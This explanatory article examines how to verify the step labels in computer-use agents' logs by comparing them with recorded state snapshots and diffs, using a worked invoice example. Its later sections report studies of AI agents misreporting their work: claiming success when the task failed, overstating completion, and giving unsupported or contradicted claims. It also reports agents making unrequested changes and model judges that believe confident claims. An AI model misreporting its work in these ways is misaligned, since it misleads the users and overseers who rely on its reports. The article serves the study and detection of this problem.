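# Checking the step labels of computer-action logs against recorded changes in state

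## Step labels, action logs and recorded state

A computer-use agent is a program, built on an AI model, that operates a computer through the same controls a person uses. It receives a task in ordinary words and a screenshot, responds with a click or some typing, receives a new screenshot, and continues until it finishes the task or reaches a step limit. Few users read the full record of a run. Most instead read step labels, which are short descriptions of what one action or a group of actions did, such as "Saved the invoice to Documents". The change a label describes may not have happened. One way to check is to compare records of the computer's state from before and after the step.

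*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), a paper on the theory of agents, separates GUI agents, which work from screenshots with a mouse and keyboard, from CLI agents, which issue text commands and receive text back. The difference matters for checking labels because a command usually returns an exit code, a number that marks success or failure, while a click returns only what the screen then shows. The paper treats exit codes as unambiguous signals. They are unambiguous about whether a command ended in an error, but a command can finish without one and still not do what its label says.

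### What the log holds

An action is one low-level operation in the log: a click, a keystroke, a command or a call to a service. Logs use few kinds of action. *WebSTAR* (He, Chawla and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of agent runs on websites, lists nine, one of which just ends the run with the agent's final answer. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for its Claude models, lists seventeen, some of which only observe (taking a screenshot, zooming in, reading the cursor's position).

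A log entry can contain very little detail, as Anthropic's own sample shows. A user asks for a picture of a cat on the desktop. Claude replies with one sentence, "I'll open the web browser to find a picture of a cat", followed by a left click at (512, 742) and a request for a screenshot. The click entry does not mention a browser. The software that carries out the click then reports back, and for most actions "OK" is enough. That "OK" means the software delivered the click, but it does not show what the application under the cursor did with it. When one action in a batch fails, the software marks it as an error and marks each later action as not executed, so a reader of the log can at least tell which actions ran.

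The detailed log in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's commercial product for building agents, records each action's type, coordinates and time, with a screenshot for each step. It also lists the websites and applications the agent opened and the credentials it used. Administrators can choose to store everything except the screenshots. The product keeps these logs for seven days by default, so they may be gone if a question about an invoice comes up at the end of the quarter.

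A log entry can also cover much more than a click. OpenAI recommends code execution for its GPT-6 Astra model, in which the model writes a script that drives the interface. A single call may combine several actions with loops and conditions. The log then contains the script, but it shows which branch of a condition ran only if the script printed output or took a screenshot that reveals it.

Raw entries have a further awkwardness, which is that the same act can leave different traces. Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction*, give the case of clicking a Save button and pressing Ctrl+S. Their remedy is to describe every log at four levels:

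- the operation, such as a primary click;
- its function and consequence, such as selecting a button, which closes a dialog box;
- the method, such as adding a chart in a spreadsheet;
- the goal, such as exporting the spreadsheet as a PDF.

Most step labels belong to the upper two levels. In this scheme, consequences are changes in the interface, and a dialog box closing does not establish that a file exists.

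### Where labels come from

Agents write some labels while they act. In Google's Gemini models, each action carries an "intent" field, for instance "Click the search box to type the destination." The model writes this text with the action, before the action runs, so it can only describe a plan. If a log viewer prints the field beside a completed action, the user may mistake it for a report of what happened.

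Other labels are written by a second model after the actions finish. Qwen's *Tool-Use Summaries* describes how Qwen Code, a coding agent from Alibaba's Qwen team, labels each batch of actions with a past-tense phrase of about thirty characters, such as "Created signup endpoint" or "Ran failing tests". The labelling model receives each tool's name, up to 300 characters each of its input and result, and the first 200 characters of the agent's most recent message. This omits any error that appears later in a long result, but usually includes the agent's statement of what it meant to do. According to Qwen's *Tool-Use Summary Design*, the compact view shows only the first batch's label when it merges neighbouring batches, so the later work appears under a description of something else.

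Some labelling models are given some evidence of an action's outcome, and others are given none. In *Towards Scalable Lightweight GUI Agents via Multi-role Orchestration* (2026), the model gets the current screenshot and the action about to run, with the instruction "Describe intent, not coordinates". It gets no screenshot of the result, so its label isn't based on any evidence of what the action did. *ProBench* (2025), a test of agents on phones, gives the model the screens from before and after each click, side by side, and has it answer "Invalid click" if they do not differ. *Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses the screenshots from before and after each event. In its example, a click at (1900.8, 29.5) becomes "bring the Codex app to the foreground". A language model then groups consecutive events that together produce one meaningful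 change in a document or other artifact. It works backward through the log, because only later events confirm that the artifact reached its new state.

Labels written afterwards can also supply reasoning that the original record lacks. The runs that He and colleagues collected from OpenAI's agent contained only screenshots and actions, and the researchers had a model insert a "thought" before each action, consisting of a description of the situation, a reason for the action and an instruction in plain language. These thoughts are reconstructions, not a record of the agent's own reasoning. They were written to train other agents and had some value for that, since a small model trained with them did better when it had four attempts at a task, though not when it had one.

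The same is true of *CUA-Suite* (Nayak, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a dataset that involved a great deal of human work. People performed about 10,000 tasks in 87 desktop applications while software recorded the screen and logged every click and keystroke. People also labelled the buttons, fields and other screen elements by hand. But a model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the text attached to each step. That text averages 497 words, of which about 18 describe the action, the closest part to a step label, and about 127 reflect on how it turned out. As Nayak and colleagues point out, a raw recording shows what the user did but not why, so the reasons given in these annotations are the model's inferences.

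In some projects, human annotators write the labels themselves. In *AndroTMem* (2026), annotators operate a phone through a special platform, see the screen respond to each action, and attach to every step a short summary, a line of reasoning and a note of any intermediate state that matters to the task. In *GUI-Robust* (2025), a model drafts the step descriptions from screenshots and actions, and people revise them. It is seldom clear from a finished label whether a person, a model or both wrote it.

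### State, snapshots and diffs

Environment state means everything an action can change: files, databases, open pages, settings and records on remote machines. On a laptop, it includes a spreadsheet in the Downloads folder, a browser tab open on a bank's site, the default printer, and a calendar entry stored only on a provider's server.

Nobody records the whole environment state, so a snapshot records part of it at one moment, for example a listing of the Documents folder at 10:02 with names, sizes and dates. A state diff lists the differences between two snapshots. If a second listing at 10:05 matches the first except for a new file called minutes.docx, the diff has one entry.

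The observation boundary is the part of the environment that the snapshots cover. If the word processor had saved minutes.docx in Downloads, both listings of Documents would be identical and the diff would be empty, even though the computer's state had changed. A check cannot detect changes outside the boundary, so an empty diff is evidence only about what is inside it.

*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* has a compact notation for the gap between state and record. If $s_t$ is the computer's state and $a_t$ the action, the next state is

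$$s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t),$$

where $T$ stands for whatever the computer does in response. The agent never receives $s_{t+1}$ itself. A GUI agent receives $y_t = \mathrm{Screenshot}(s_{t+1})$, and many different states produce the same screenshot: a folder window that happens to be closed looks the same whether the folder holds the new file or not. The formula also simplifies, since the action is the only thing in it that changes the state. On a real machine, background programs and other people change it too, and a difference between two snapshots may have nothing to do with the labelled step.

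Usage in the field is looser than these definitions. Google's guide has a step named "Capture the new environment state", but the snapshot taken there has a narrow boundary. The software captures a screenshot, which the sample code returns with the page's address.

### Three questions about one label

Suppose a user asks an agent to stop a shop's marketing emails, and the agent's log includes the step label "Turned off marketing emails". A reader could doubt this label in three ways.

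*Does the label match the actions?* The log is the main evidence here, because it shows whether there was a click on the marketing switch in the shop's settings. *ANCHOR* (2026), a method for generating training data for agents, has a model compare a proposed description with the recorded action and the visual change around it, and answer only whether the two refer to the same operation. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues measured something close to this when they compared their automatic labels with manual ones over 2,342 actions. The two agreed on 77.3 to 87.3 percent of actions, depending on which part of the label they compared. Both sets of labels come from reading a log, so even perfect agreement would not show whether the shop stored the new setting.

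*Did the claimed effect occur?* A claimed effect is a change in the world stated or implied by a label, in this case that the shop's record for this customer now has marketing emails off. The click doesn't show whether this happened, because some settings pages discard changes unless the user also presses "Save changes". Checking the effect requires evidence about the state after the step. *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) uses screenshots as that evidence. A model receives screenshots from before and after an action, with boxes around the regions that changed and a written description of the change, and judges whether the action achieved its goal. The prompt includes an instruction to treat the written description as absolute ground truth, so an error in it is likely to make the verdict wrong.

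In a simpler case from OpenAI's guide, an agent fills in a form to create a visitor badge for someone named Mira. When the agent has finished, the surrounding script checks the result on the page, not the agent's own answer, and raises an error unless the text is exactly "Badge ready: Mira".

The user's whole task can fail even if the shop stored the setting correctly, for example if the messages that annoyed the user came from a different company. *ANCHOR* uses a separate prompt to judge whether the whole task succeeded, giving a model the task, the full run and the screenshots.

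A run can succeed at its task even if some of its steps are poor. He and colleagues started from about 21,000 runs and kept the 13,338 that a model judged successful. A second model then graded every step in those runs and marked fewer than half as correct. "Correct" meant that the step helped the task and that no better action was available, so the grader marked down a pointless scroll even if the page scrolled exactly as described. The grader also agreed with a human on only 73 of 100 sampled steps, and when they disagreed, the grader was more often the stricter one. The result is good evidence that successful runs can contain many poor steps, but it is of little use for estimating how many labels are false.

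Checking step labels against recorded changes in state is meant to determine whether the claimed effects occurred. It relies on the log being accurate, and the user decides whether the effects were worth having.

### The March invoice

The test case is a small invented run in which a user asks an agent to save the March invoice as a PDF and email it to the accountant. The log, trimmed to the relevant entries, has six actions under two labels.

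| No. | Action in the log | Step label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Click "Export" in the invoicing program | Saved the March invoice to Documents |
| 2 | Type the file name invoice-march.pdf | (same label) |
| 3 | Click "Save" | (same label) |
| 4 | Open the webmail page | Emailed the invoice to the accountant |
| 5 | Attach a file to a message | (same label) |
| 6 | Click "Send" | (same label) |

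## What a step label claims

The first label in the invoice run, "Saved the March invoice to Documents", contains at least five claims. Each claim becomes testable once someone writes it as a postcondition, a statement that must be true after the step if the claimed effect occurred.

| Part of the claim | Source in the label | Postcondition |
|---|---|---|
| Object | "the March invoice" | The file carries the number of the invoice that the invoicing program lists for March |
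| Operation | "Saved" | The state diff contains a new file, or an old file with new contents |
| Place | "to Documents" | The file's path lies inside the user's Documents folder |
| Content | unstated | The file opens, and its customer, items and total match the program's record |
| Persistence | unstated, but part of what "saved" means | The file is still on the disk after the invoicing program closes |

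The table leaves out the file name and the PDF format because the label mentions neither. The name comes from the log and the format from the user's request. If the program finds an older "invoice-march.pdf" in the folder and writes "invoice-march (1).pdf" instead, the label is still true.

*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction. In their system, a model inspects a computer after an agent has finished working on it. If the task was to save a note, the note's text and its persistence are requirements, but a storage folder that the model discovers along the way is only a place to look. The invoice's folder is a requirement because the label names it.

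*Veritas* (2026), a system that writes checking programs for agent tasks, aims for the loosest checks that still separate right results from wrong ones. For the invoice, this favours a postcondition that compares the number and the total rather than the whole file byte by byte, since two exports of the same invoice may differ in an embedded creation time. *Veritas* also declares claims unchecked when the evidence cannot test them. A checker with only a folder listing should therefore leave the content row unchecked rather than substitute a test such as "the file is larger than zero bytes".

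Existing tests of agents use such predicates. The messaging check in AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks, searches the phone's message database for the destination number and the text, according to the survey *Work Agents* (2026). Those two predicates cover the recipient and the content, but not whether the message reached the other phone. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) tests agents on replicas of Slack, Google Calendar and two other services. Each of its requirements has four parts: the kind of change (added, deleted or updated), the type of record, conditions on the record's fields, and an expected count. In that format, the invoice label becomes one added file, in Documents, containing the March invoice's number.

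Some checkers don't establish what a step's effects should be before judging it. In a prompt from *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), a model is given the history of actions and the current page and has to judge whether the last action achieved its effects. The model must identify those effects and judge them in the same answer, so when it is wrong, it is hard to tell whether it misread the claim or the page.

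### Add lists, delete lists and the frame problem

Planning researchers have had an exact notation for effects since at least 1970, when Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, described a program for planning a robot's movements. The program represents the world as a set of logical statements, such as AT(B, b) for "object B is at place b". Each of the robot's possible actions has preconditions, an add list of statements that become true, and a delete list of statements that the planner can no longer rely on. For pushing an object $u$ from place $x$ to place $y$, where ATR gives the robot's own position, the lists are

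$$\text{delete: } AT(u,x),\ ATR(x) \qquad \text{add: } AT(u,y),\ ATR(y).$$

A label's delete list is easy to overlook. "Copied the invoice to Archive" and "Moved the invoice to Archive" have the same add list, but the delete list for "moved" also includes the invoice in its old folder. If the invoice was only copied, a check that looks only in Archive would pass the "moved" label as well as the "copied" one.

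To save memory, Nilsson and Fikes had their planner, STRIPS, store each state it considered as a list of additions to the initial state and a list of deletions from it. These lists amount to a state diff, except that STRIPS derived them from descriptions of actions before the robot moved, while a real state diff comes from observation. A step label is closer to an action description than to a state diff. Checking a label means comparing the additions and deletions a reader would infer from its words with those the snapshots show.

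Neither list covers what stays the same. In formal logic, this leads to the frame problem, which is how to describe an action's effects without also listing everything it leaves unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with one rule that an object has the colour it was just painted and another that it has the position it was just moved to. If a person paints an object blue and then moves it to the garden, these rules do not imply that it is still blue, because they allow for the possibility that moving it changed its colour. Writing a separate rule for every property that each action leaves unchanged would take almost $M \times N$ rules for $M$ actions and $N$ properties.

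The STRIPS planner deals with this by convention, assuming that any statement the lists don't name remains true. Logicians have since largely solved the technical problem. In *"And nothing else"*, Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter found the same gap in formal specifications of software procedures, where the usual style cannot express that a procedure changes nothing else.

People who read step labels apply roughly the STRIPS convention without noticing. Someone who reads that the agent saved an invoice assumes that the customer list hasn't changed. That assumption is safe in a planner, where the model changes only in the ways listed for each action, but it's a guess on a real computer. The same step may also have marked the invoice as sent or overwritten last year's copy.

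Whether something counts as "unchanged" also depends on which properties one records. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made this point by inventing the word "fridgeon" for any particle at a time when his fridge is on. Switching the fridge on or off then changes every particle in the universe, because each one becomes a fridgeon or stops being one. Similarly, a snapshot that listed each file's age in seconds would show every file as changed after every step.

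### Attempts, effects, purposes and judgements

The label "Clicked Save" describes an attempt. A state diff cannot confirm an attempt, which may leave the state unchanged, but the log can. *AgentEval* (2026), a method for assessing agents that change stored data, includes a run in which the caller is "alice" but the agent's first resolution request names "audit" as the resolver. The simulated system rejects the request, and the state fingerprints before and after it are identical. "Sent the resolution request" would be a true label for that step, but "Resolved the request" would not.

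The label "Saved the file" describes an effect. State diffs are well suited to checking labels of this kind, as long as the effect occurs in a part of the system whose state is recorded.

The label "Backed up the invoice" names a purpose. Part of this is testable, since a backup requires a second copy and a diff can show whether one was made. Whether the copy serves as a backup depends on the kind of loss it must protect against. A duplicate in the same folder helps if the user deletes the original by accident, but not if the disk fails. The files don't show why the agent made the copy.

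Commit messages, the short descriptions programmers attach to code changes, are closely analogous to step labels. In *CodeFuse-CommitEval*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a model to falsify accurate messages in seven ways, then tested whether six other models could detect the mismatch with the code diff. The most accurate of the six under a plain prompt, gpt-oss-20B, detected 90 percent of the false file names and 75 percent of the false operations, but only 52 percent of the false purposes. In one case, the diff removed a line of debugging code to fix a bug, but the falsified message gave the purpose as better monitoring. No prompting method the researchers tried led to a correct answer. Stronger models may well guess better, but the diff alone cannot show which purpose is true because the same deletion could serve either one.

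The label "Fixed the layout" is a judgement. A diff can show that the left margin went from one centimetre to two, but whether that fixed the layout depends on a standard that is not in the label. The claim becomes testable if someone supplies a standard, such as "the invoice fits on one page and no text overlaps the table". The test is only as good as that standard, and the user may have had a different one in mind.

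Vague verbs can fall into more than one of these groups, or into none. "Updated the customer's address" is fairly clear in STRIPS terms, because the old address goes on the delete list and a new one on the add list. "Updated the spreadsheet" is true if a single cell changed, which is probably less than the reader assumes. Even careful readers disagree about what "updated" covers. People checked 700 of the falsified messages in *CodeFuse-CommitEval* and found that six were accurate, in some cases because "updated some code" and "added code" can describe the same change.

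The label "Submitted the expense form" could mean that the agent pressed the Submit button, that the employer's server received the form, or that the form is in an approver's queue. Most people would read it as more than a button press, so a checker should look for a record on the receiving side and treat a click in the log as evidence only that the agent tried to submit the form.

"Handled the refund request" is a worse label because it doesn't imply a specific postcondition. The agent may have approved the refund, refused it, forwarded the message or archived it. A checker can read the log, find that the agent clicked "Approve", and test whether the refund exists. This is sensible, but it tests a narrower claim, which the user should see in place of the original label.

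### Two directions of checking

Let $C$ be the set of changes that a label claims and $D$ the set of changes in the state diff. A checker can test whether every claimed change happened ($C \subseteq D$) and whether the label claims every change that happened ($D \subseteq C$).

Descriptions can claim changes that were never made or omit significant ones that were. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,247 pull requests, which are proposed changes to code, written and described by AI agents. The study's automatic score flagged 1.7 percent as clear mismatches, but it caught only 55 percent of the mismatches that people had found in a hand-checked sample. Among 432 descriptions that people judged partly or wholly wrong, 45.4 percent claimed changes that the code did not contain, and 22.0 percent left out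 significant changes. The study probably overstates the share of false claims, because it used the same score to find many of the candidates, and that score gave its largest weight to descriptions that mention types of file the agent had not touched.

Many checkers test only whether the expected changes happened, not whether the agent made others. *AgentSkiller* (2026), a method for generating training data, accepts a run if the agent made every change in a reference solution, even if it also made others. The validators in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) likewise check for the requested state, so an agent that creates the right record and then a second one passes. The same paper counted writes on tasks that only asked for information, where any write is unrequested, and found them on 9 of 465 tasks for an agent working through a terminal. That count is based on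 logged requests, so it would miss anything a server did on its own in response.

Other checkers require the expected changes to be present and unexpected changes to be absent. The checker by Pysklo and colleagues fails a run if the diff contains any change that matches no requirement, apart from changes to fields on an ignore list, such as the time of the last update. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires the changes that occurred to match exactly those that an application approved. In its main example, an agent marks invoice 4711 as paid, and an automatic database rule also inserts a notification that nobody approved. Reading back the invoice row would confirm the payment status but would not reveal the notification.

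Even a check in both directions covers only what the diff contains. The replicas that Pysklo and colleagues built leave out internal side effects such as notifications, which they consider irrelevant to scoring agents, so their rule against unexplained changes could not catch a notification like the one for invoice 4711. Reading a tool's reply does not replace recording a wide range of state, because the reply may contain only "success" while other fields change, as the instructions in *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) state explicitly. A diff between two snapshots also shows only net change. If an agent charges a card twice and refunds one charge, the final balance looks right, but *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), a paper on duplicate effects, still counts the second charge.

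Requiring a step label to match the recorded changes exactly is too strict. A six-word label has no room to mention an update to the program's list of recent files. A more useful standard is whether the reader would have wanted to know about the omitted change. The severity classes in *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a paper on damage by agents, are a reasonable guide. They rate recoverable metadata as low, corrupted workflow data as medium, and a deleted record or an email to an outsider as high. If the agent saved the March invoice and also deleted February's, "Saved the March invoice to Documents" is true but badly misleading. A checker should report the deletion separately and not mark the label false.

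### When a matching change shows that a label is true

Suppose the diff does contain a change that matches the label, a new file called invoice-march.pdf in Documents. This shows that the label is true only if four premises hold, and each of them can be false even when the file is there.

1. *The snapshots cover the place where the effect would appear.* The snapshots might list a local copy of Documents, while the user's real Documents folder is on a company server that the file never reached.
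2. *Someone took the snapshots at the right times.* The second snapshot might catch the file half a second before the invoicing program hits an error and deletes it.
3. *The step caused the change.* The export might have failed while a syncing program downloaded the same invoice from the user's other computer.
4. *The change satisfies the claim's full meaning.* The file might contain February's invoice.

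Checking systems are usually designed to ensure that some of these premises hold. For the first premise, *StateAct* (2026), a desktop agent with a separate final check, requires evidence from the exact file or application store that the task names. It rejects evidence found only in a side file that the agent created. The second premise is harder to ensure when reads lag behind writes. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* uses a model in which a read at time $t$ shows only effects from before $t - \lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the lag, so a snapshot can also be too early to show a real effect.

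*Davinci-Tool* (2026), a method for building training tasks, addresses the third premise by testing each target condition on the initial state and revising any that is already true. This prevents an agent from getting credit for a file that already existed, but it doesn't rule out the syncing program as the cause of a change. Pysklo and colleagues do rule it out by running each task in an isolated environment where only the agent acts. A user's laptop isn't isolated in this way, so attributing a change there requires other evidence, such as a replay.

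The fourth premise depends most on how carefully someone wrote the postconditions. *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026; a different system from the one of the same name above) gives the example of a task that requires notes on every slide of a presentation. One slide without notes is enough to show that the task failed, but showing that it succeeded requires evidence about every slide. A checker that stops after finding notes on the first three slides has confirmed only "added notes to some slides".

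Interpreting a missing change requires fewer assumptions than interpreting a recorded one, because there is no change to attribute to the step. If the snapshots cover the right place at the right times and no matching file appears, the diff contradicts the label, unless an identical file was already there and the step had nothing to change. If the coverage or timing is in doubt, the missing file doesn't show whether the label is true.

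## Why the agent's own account is weak evidence

When the snapshots leave a label undecided, the checker still has the agent's own report that the step worked. Several studies from 2026 compared agents' accounts of their work with independent records and found frequent disagreement. Nearly all of this evidence concerns reports on whole tasks, written by agents that edit code or call software services, so it bears on step labels only indirectly.

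### Asserted and attested evidence

Evidence is asserted if it comes from what the agent says or intends, and attested if it comes from an observation of the state. In the invoice run, the label "Saved the March invoice to Documents" is asserted, as is any note in which the agent planned to save the file. A folder listing from the recording software is attested.

The action log is stronger evidence than the agent's own account but weaker than a recorded change in state. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared coding agents' plans and final reports with their logs. They treat the log as an independent record because the software around the agent, not the agent itself, writes it as each call happens. The log is therefore independent evidence that the agent clicked "Save", but not that the file was saved.

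A log can also contain the agent's own words. If the agent runs a script that prints "Invoice saved" without checking anything, the phrase appears in the log as program output even if the save failed. A useful test for any piece of evidence is whether it would look different if the effect had not occurred. A complete folder listing passes this test, but the printed phrase and a label that a model wrote before the click do not.

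A second model that sees the agent's messages, as Qwen Code's does, can repeat the agent's claim in a label that looks like an outside description. A label therefore isn't attested just because a second model wrote it.

### False success

False success occurs when an agent claims to have completed a task but the state of the environment contradicts the claim. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of an airline's agent that tells a customer it has changed a reservation and refunded $686 when the database has no record of this. The study used programs, not human readers, to decide whether each task had succeeded.

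The first part of the study used 9,876 runs from tau2-bench, a customer service simulation in which a program compares the final state with the one the task required. The runs came from eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 1,730 of them failed. Advani sorted these failures by searching each closing message for phrases signalling completion ("successfully", "all set") and phrases signalling an admission of failure or a handover ("unable", "transferred to a human"). A failed run counted as a false success if its message matched only completion phrases. This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous cases. Hand labels for 200 of the runs agreed with the automatic ones 91.5 percent of the time.

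False successes made up 45 to 48 percent of failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3 percent in telecom. In telecom the simulated customer can also check the state, which may discourage or expose false claims. The study presents this explanation as a hypothesis because it covers only one such domain, with 15 false successes. The share also varied by model, from 13 percent of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In its written reasoning, Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to argue that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

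All of these are shares of failed runs, so they say little by themselves about how far to trust a claim of completion. For that, the successful runs have to go in as well. If all 8,146 of them ended with such a claim, the share of claims that were false was

$$\frac{616}{616 + 8146} \approx 7\%,$$

or up to 11 percent if the ambiguous messages also read as claims. Since 17.5 percent of all runs failed, the agent's word does carry some information. It carried much less in retail, where the same calculation gives about 12 percent, than in telecom, where it gives 0.4 percent.

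The second part used AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated email, payment, music and shopping apps. Agents finish a task by writing "success" or "fail" in a database field, so nobody has to interpret their wording. Advani kept only the agent designs that sometimes wrote "fail", which left 1,879 failed runs with an explicit status. The agent had written "success" in 75.8 percent of them. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, which are old now, so the percentage is a poor guide to current agents.

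In a typical false success in those logs, the agent sent read requests for transactions, payment cards or liked songs, then claimed to have completed the task without sending any request that could have changed anything. This pattern is more useful than the percentage because a checker can look for it in a log before opening any snapshots.

### Why model judges did poorly

A common way to monitor agents is to have another language model read the run and decide whether it succeeded. Advani tested five such judges and scored them by AUROC, which on tau2-bench is the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

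The best result, 0.64, came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it did not see the agent's closing message, and giving it the full task specification did not help. All three judges that were examined more closely relied on confident wording, in effect treating the agent's claim of success as evidence of success. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated runs that ended in completion phrases as 0.27 to 0.36 more complete than runs that ended in an admission of failure, regardless of what had actually happened.

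The best judge on AppWorld reached an AUROC of 0.54, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. The judges had to say whether the task was complete, and the comparison was between false successes and honest failures. The task was incomplete in both groups, so a perfect judge would answer "no" to every run and score both groups about the same, which gives an AUROC of about 0.5. The tau2-bench result does not have this problem, although all five judges are older models.

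Simple text classifiers scored higher, at 0.83 on tau2-bench and 0.95 on AppWorld. They learn from labelled examples which words or sequences of calls tend to accompany false success. When a classifier flagged the most suspicious tenth of tau2-bench runs, it caught 72 percent of the false successes, compared with 13 percent for the best judge, though half of its flags were false alarms. This is accurate enough to choose which runs a person should review first. However, the classifiers do not check the state, and they depend on familiar vocabulary. Their score fell to 0.69 or below when they were trained on one domain (airline or retail) and tested on the other. For high-stakes work, Advani recommends checking the run against the environment directly, although verifiers that inspect state also make mistakes.

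### Reports from real coding sessions

The other studies all drew on SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 work reports with the records of the work that preceded them. Of the reports, 162 (37.24 percent) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 contained two or more.

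"Unfaithful" covers both contradicted and unsupported claims, so the 37.24 percent includes both. A claim is contradicted if the records show that it is false. One agent reported that the number of pending to-do items had gone from 6 to 14, while the directory listing showed 10. A claim is unsupported if it goes beyond what the records show, though it may still be true. Another agent ran a program that checks code for errors, kept only the output line "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied.", and reported "All clean." The line shows that the check ran, but not that it found no errors (a later check found one). A state checker should mark unsupported claims "undetermined", not "contradicted".

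Yang and colleagues classified the errors using a separate set of 339 claims from cases in which a user objected and the agent then admitted the problem. The shares therefore describe errors that somebody noticed. They add up to more than 100 percent because a claim can belong to several categories.

| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done" after pushing its work to the wrong repository |
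| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The count of 14 to-do items |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent named one audio component as the cause of silence, though no test had isolated it |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent called a fix "deployed and healthy" on the strength of a health check of the older version |

Much of the work behind these claims was real. The agent that reported "Done" had merged the changes and passed 225 tests, but then pushed the changes to the wrong place.

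The same researchers built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the log, guided by the four categories. In a test on 2,356 claims from 409 reports, it caught 87 percent of the unfaithful claims, and 91 percent of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. F1 combines these two percentages into one score. FaithDetector's macro-F1, the average of its F1 for unfaithful claims and its F1 for faithful ones, was 93.06 percent. Given only a one-sentence request, the same model had a macro-F1 of 80.42 percent and caught 60 percent of the unfaithful claims.

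FaithDetector and the annotators who wrote the answer key both used the log rather than the live state. FaithDetector's score therefore measures how well it agrees with careful readers of a log. In one false alarm, an agent claimed that installing packages had created package-lock.json. The annotators accepted the claim because the log showed that the file was absent beforehand and that the installation succeeded. FaithDetector flagged it because nobody had checked for the file afterwards. This was probably too strict as a reading of the log, but one directory listing would have shown whether the file existed.

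Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that, across 5,115 sessions, the average report failed to mention 90.6 percent of the logged actions. Much of this figure comes from their method, which matched each claim to at most one action. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims, so a report of that size could cover at most 7 percent of the log. Even a summary no reader would mind, such as "Saved the March invoice to Documents", would count as omitting two of its three actions.

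They also found that the further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the log. A labelling model that is given the agent's intentions could easily make the same error.

They also tried to measure how many claims had no support in the log, using a language model to decide the cases that simple matching rules could not. When they coded 99 of those claims by hand, they found support for 36 percent, while the model had accepted 67 percent. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was only 0.185. Because the model failed this check, they draw no conclusion from the resulting figure of 35.3 percent unsupported claims. The check does show that the model gave agents far too much credit even when it had the log. One claim that failed the hand check was "All tests pass." The agent had searched through the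 test files but had never run them.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), from the research organisation Transluce, found much lower rates. A model checked 8,600 sessions for "overselling", in which the agent made its work sound more complete or better verified than the evidence supported. Severe overselling appeared in 1.8 percent of SWE-chat sessions and 0.1 percent of Transluce's own sessions.

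These figures cover only severe cases. Under the scoring instructions in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a case is severe only if the conduct is flagrant or the consequences are serious, and an honest mistake does not count as flagrant. One agent listed a new navigation link under "Verified working" although the link was on a page behind a login that the agent could not get past. The instructions class this as overselling but not as severe, so the 1.8 percent excludes it, even though a state checker should catch this kind of claim.

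### Why the rates differ so much

| Source | What counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advani, tau2-bench | Closing message claims completion | 1,730 failed runs | 36% |
| Advani, AppWorld | Agent records "success" | 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status | 75.8% |
| Yang and colleagues | Any contradicted or unsupported claim | 435 reports | 37.24% |
| Zhang, SWE-chat | Severe overselling | 4,788 sessions | 1.8% |
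| Zhang, Transluce | Severe overselling | 3,627 sessions | 0.1% |

The 37.24 percent and 1.8 percent figures come from the same collection of sessions, but the first is about twenty times the second. Most of that gap is probably due to different definitions. A report with one wrong count among ten accurate statements would be included in the higher figure but almost never in the lower one. The AppWorld figure is high partly because it excludes every successful run, and probably also because it comes from old models.

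The kind of work also matters. A researcher who reports a good deal of overselling in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* says it is probably more common and more visible when tasks are difficult, results are hard to check, or runs are long and unsupervised. Such differences might explain why Transluce's own sessions had so few severe cases, but Zhang cautions that comparisons between models are unreliable because the models handled different work.

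### What carries over to step labels

None of these percentages is an estimate of how many step labels are false. A label for three clicks can be wrong in fewer ways than a report on an afternoon's programming. About a third of the claims that Yang and colleagues classified overstated how complete a piece of work was, such as a claim that all changes were in place when the page still had old controls. A label such as "Saved the March invoice to Documents" describes one step rather than a whole project.

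Other errors also apply to computer use. In 56 of the 339 claims, the agent treated an intermediate result as proof of a further effect, as when an agent clicks "Save" and reports "Saved" without confirming it. In 13, it credited real work to the wrong object, much as an agent might export February's invoice and label it March's. Since a click returns less feedback than a command, unsupported labels may be more common in computer use, though none of these studies measured that. Some false labels have no state change to compare them with, such as a claim to have read a file that the agent never opened.

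Small error rates also add up over a long log. If one label in a hundred is false and the errors are independent, a 40-label log has about a one-in-three chance of containing at least one false label.

### Whether stronger models will solve the problem

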